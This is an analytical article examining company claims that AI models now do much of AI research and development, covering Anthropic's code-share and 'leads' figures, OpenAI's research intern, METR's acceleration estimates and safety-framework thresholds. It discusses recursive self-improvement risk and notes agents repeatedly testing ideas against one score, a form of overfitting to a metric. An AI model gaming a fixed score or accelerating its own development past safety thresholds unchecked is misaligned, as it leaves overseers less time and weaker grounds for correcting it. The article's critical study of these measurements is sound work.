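AI companies now publish figures on how much of this work their models do. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (R&D). In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Neither company claims that AI systems now do AI research without people, though a reader could easily conclude that from these statements.

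Broad terms add to the confusion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, applies "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. By that definition, the term covers even an engineer using a chatbot to fix a bug faster.

### Six questions

Six questions help to establish what a claim covers:

1. Which decisions did people supply? If they chose the question and the measure of success, the agent was optimising. If they also supplied the method and the expected result, it was reproducing.
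2. Who scored the result, and how? A program that counts errors leaves little room for argument. A company's own model, or a survey of how productive people feel, leaves much more.
3. Could the agent have known the answer? It may have read the solution in training or found it in the files it received.
4. How many attempts were there, and who chose which ones to report?
5. What did people achieve with the same time and money?
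6. Does the figure describe the share of work that AI does, the speed of the work or the quality of the results? Agents can take over a larger share without speeding anything up, for instance by doing extra work that nobody needed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* answers most of these questions for one project, which the company calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The problem was again how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The Claude agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

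People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. That is optimisation as defined here, though the agents still had a great deal to decide. They also had ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked 40 hours each. The agents could test many ideas against the same score, which may be one reason the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The result is still impressive, but "open-ended" means that the agents could choose their method, not their question.

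### Who writes the code

The 80% figure is the share of lines merged by staff into Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include some that other programs generate automatically. The count is fairly objective, but it covers much more than research. In April, for example, Claude contributed over 800 fixes for errors in the company's API.

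The share of code Claude writes also doesn't show how much human work it has replaced. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, it wrote 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Even if it replaced every line the engineer used to write, at least 84% of its code (5.4/6.4) would be additional. Some of this extra code is useful, but it includes exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that staff would otherwise not have done. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

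Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if half of an engineer's time goes on planning and review that every piece of code needs, even instant coding would only double the output. The eightfold rise could mean that Claude also speeds up planning and review, or that each line now gets less of them.

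Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. In one task, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The cause was hard to find but easy to confirm, since the right fix stops the crashes, and open research seldom offers such a clear test.

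### What it means to lead research

Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI for the 26% figure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

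Over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above in August, but none of the areas it measured had reached AL5. At AL5, the system would have to identify the problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. At AL4, a person may still supply the question and the measure of success. The prompt could ask for anything from a repaired script to a better training method, so the 26% doesn't show how much invention is involved.

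Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. These ratings could overstate the agents' part, because agents tend to leave a written record of what they do, while people may settle a project's direction in conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic recognises the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

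The share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February, but a scale with steps can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose AI "leads" a task once it can do 80% of the work. If agents went from doing 75% of the work to 85% on a quarter of all tasks, the share they lead would jump by 25 percentage points, although they did only slightly more of each of those tasks.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time and the older Opus 4.5's 51% of the time.

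The improvement is probably real, but the comparison with people favors the models because it uses moments when the researchers made mistakes. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers made a mistake in one choice out of ten, then at these rates the judge would prefer a model's suggestion about 24% of the time overall.

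### The research intern

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The claim is therefore about carrying out research, and the definition doesn't require the intern to work unaided.

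In practice, people still intervened at least once over six months in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The tasks in the definition can be several times longer. If an agent had a 50% chance of getting through each eight-hour stretch without help, it would complete a three-day task unaided only 12.5% of the time. But an intervention may be a brief correction, and an intern who needs a few of them can still save a researcher days of work.

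An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those probably include many where judging the result was the hard part. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate to agents. They may have kept for themselves the work they expected agents to do badly, which would raise the success rate.

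OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. A workday here is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent running time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

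OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list of AI R&D tasks from Epoch AI. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output. This fits the company's account of who sets priorities. The small fraction is weak evidence of how much agents influence those priorities, though, because a sentence that changes a project's direction adds far less to the output than a routine program of thousands of words.

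The number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record at OpenAI in August. The company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase. More experiments also may not speed up progress if the additional ones are less well chosen.

### Measuring the speed of progress

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, instead of how much its agents do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

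METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems designing their own successors.)

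METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has risen to 1.9 times its old level and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. A company's pace of progress can therefore double even if AI alone would not have doubled it.

These figures have several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Without the newest of them, Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.)

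Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's judgement is still more independent than a company's rating of itself. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In March, the median estimate among 130 of them was a fourfold gain. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Even an accurate answer would describe one person's productivity, not the company's. By the bottleneck calculation, speeding up only half of a project by a factor of 12 makes the whole project 1.85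 times as fast.

A company's published figures can also be too low. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic had a motive to overstate the speedup, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome rapid progress, but it also had a motive to understate it, since a doubling would cross a threshold in its safety policy.

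### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's plan for the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for AI R&D, because a model that speeds up AI development leaves less time to make the next one safe. The table gives Anthropic's threshold as of November 2026, OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

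| Company | Threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve | Speed |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Usefulness to researchers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Quality or speed |
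| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Share of work |

None of these thresholds is a benchmark score, so the companies have to infer whether a model has crossed one. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, its tests included PaperBench, which requires reproducing papers, and MLE-bench, which requires optimisation. Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, another optimisation test. None of the three requires the agent to choose a research question.

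Such tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one, because a model that can't get research code to run is not a superhuman research scientist, but one that can may still choose poor questions. Once models score near the maximum, the tests can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic had already reached that point with all its AI R&D tests by the time of an earlier system card, according to a thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong.

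Companies then need other evidence, such as surveys and estimates of speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Estimating AI's effect on the speed of research requires knowing how fast progress would have been without it, which nobody can observe. METR used Anthropic's own earlier pace for comparison. This would overstate AI's effect if the earlier period was unusually slow, and understate it if improvements have since become harder to find, because progress without AI would then have slowed.

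This uncertainty helps explain why judgements differed so much in the autumn of 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same card, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

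On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A reader who saw only one of them could have been misled.

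### Two opposite mistakes

Success at reproducing papers doesn't prove that a model can invent new research. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, on which AI systems went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months, and reasonably calls reproducing research a prerequisite for original research, but meeting a prerequisite isn't enough. Suppose that 95% of agents able to invent would pass a reproduction test, but so would 80% of those unable to. If an agent had a 10% chance of being able to invent, passing the test would raise that chance only to about 12%. If every recent agent passes, whether or not it can invent, passing doesn't change the estimate at all.

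AI that fails at invention can still speed up research. The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote papers that the original authors rejected, but they also did all the engineering. Suppose a team can test 100 ideas a month and 5 of them work. If agents let the team test 200 ideas, all still thought of by people, and the success rate stays the same, it gets 10 improvements a month, twice as many as before.

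METR's investigation of Anthropic supports this distinction. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's conclusions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. According to his summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but development could still speed up further.

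In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised Anthropic for arguing that the risk was low without allowing for the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

Outsiders can't tell from a speed-up alone whether agents have begun to supply their own ideas. They would also need to know where the successful ideas came from. According to thezvi, METR had access to internal documents on agents' autonomous contributions and to records that credit progress to particular staff. McCandlish said Anthropic won't publish exactly what is driving the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.
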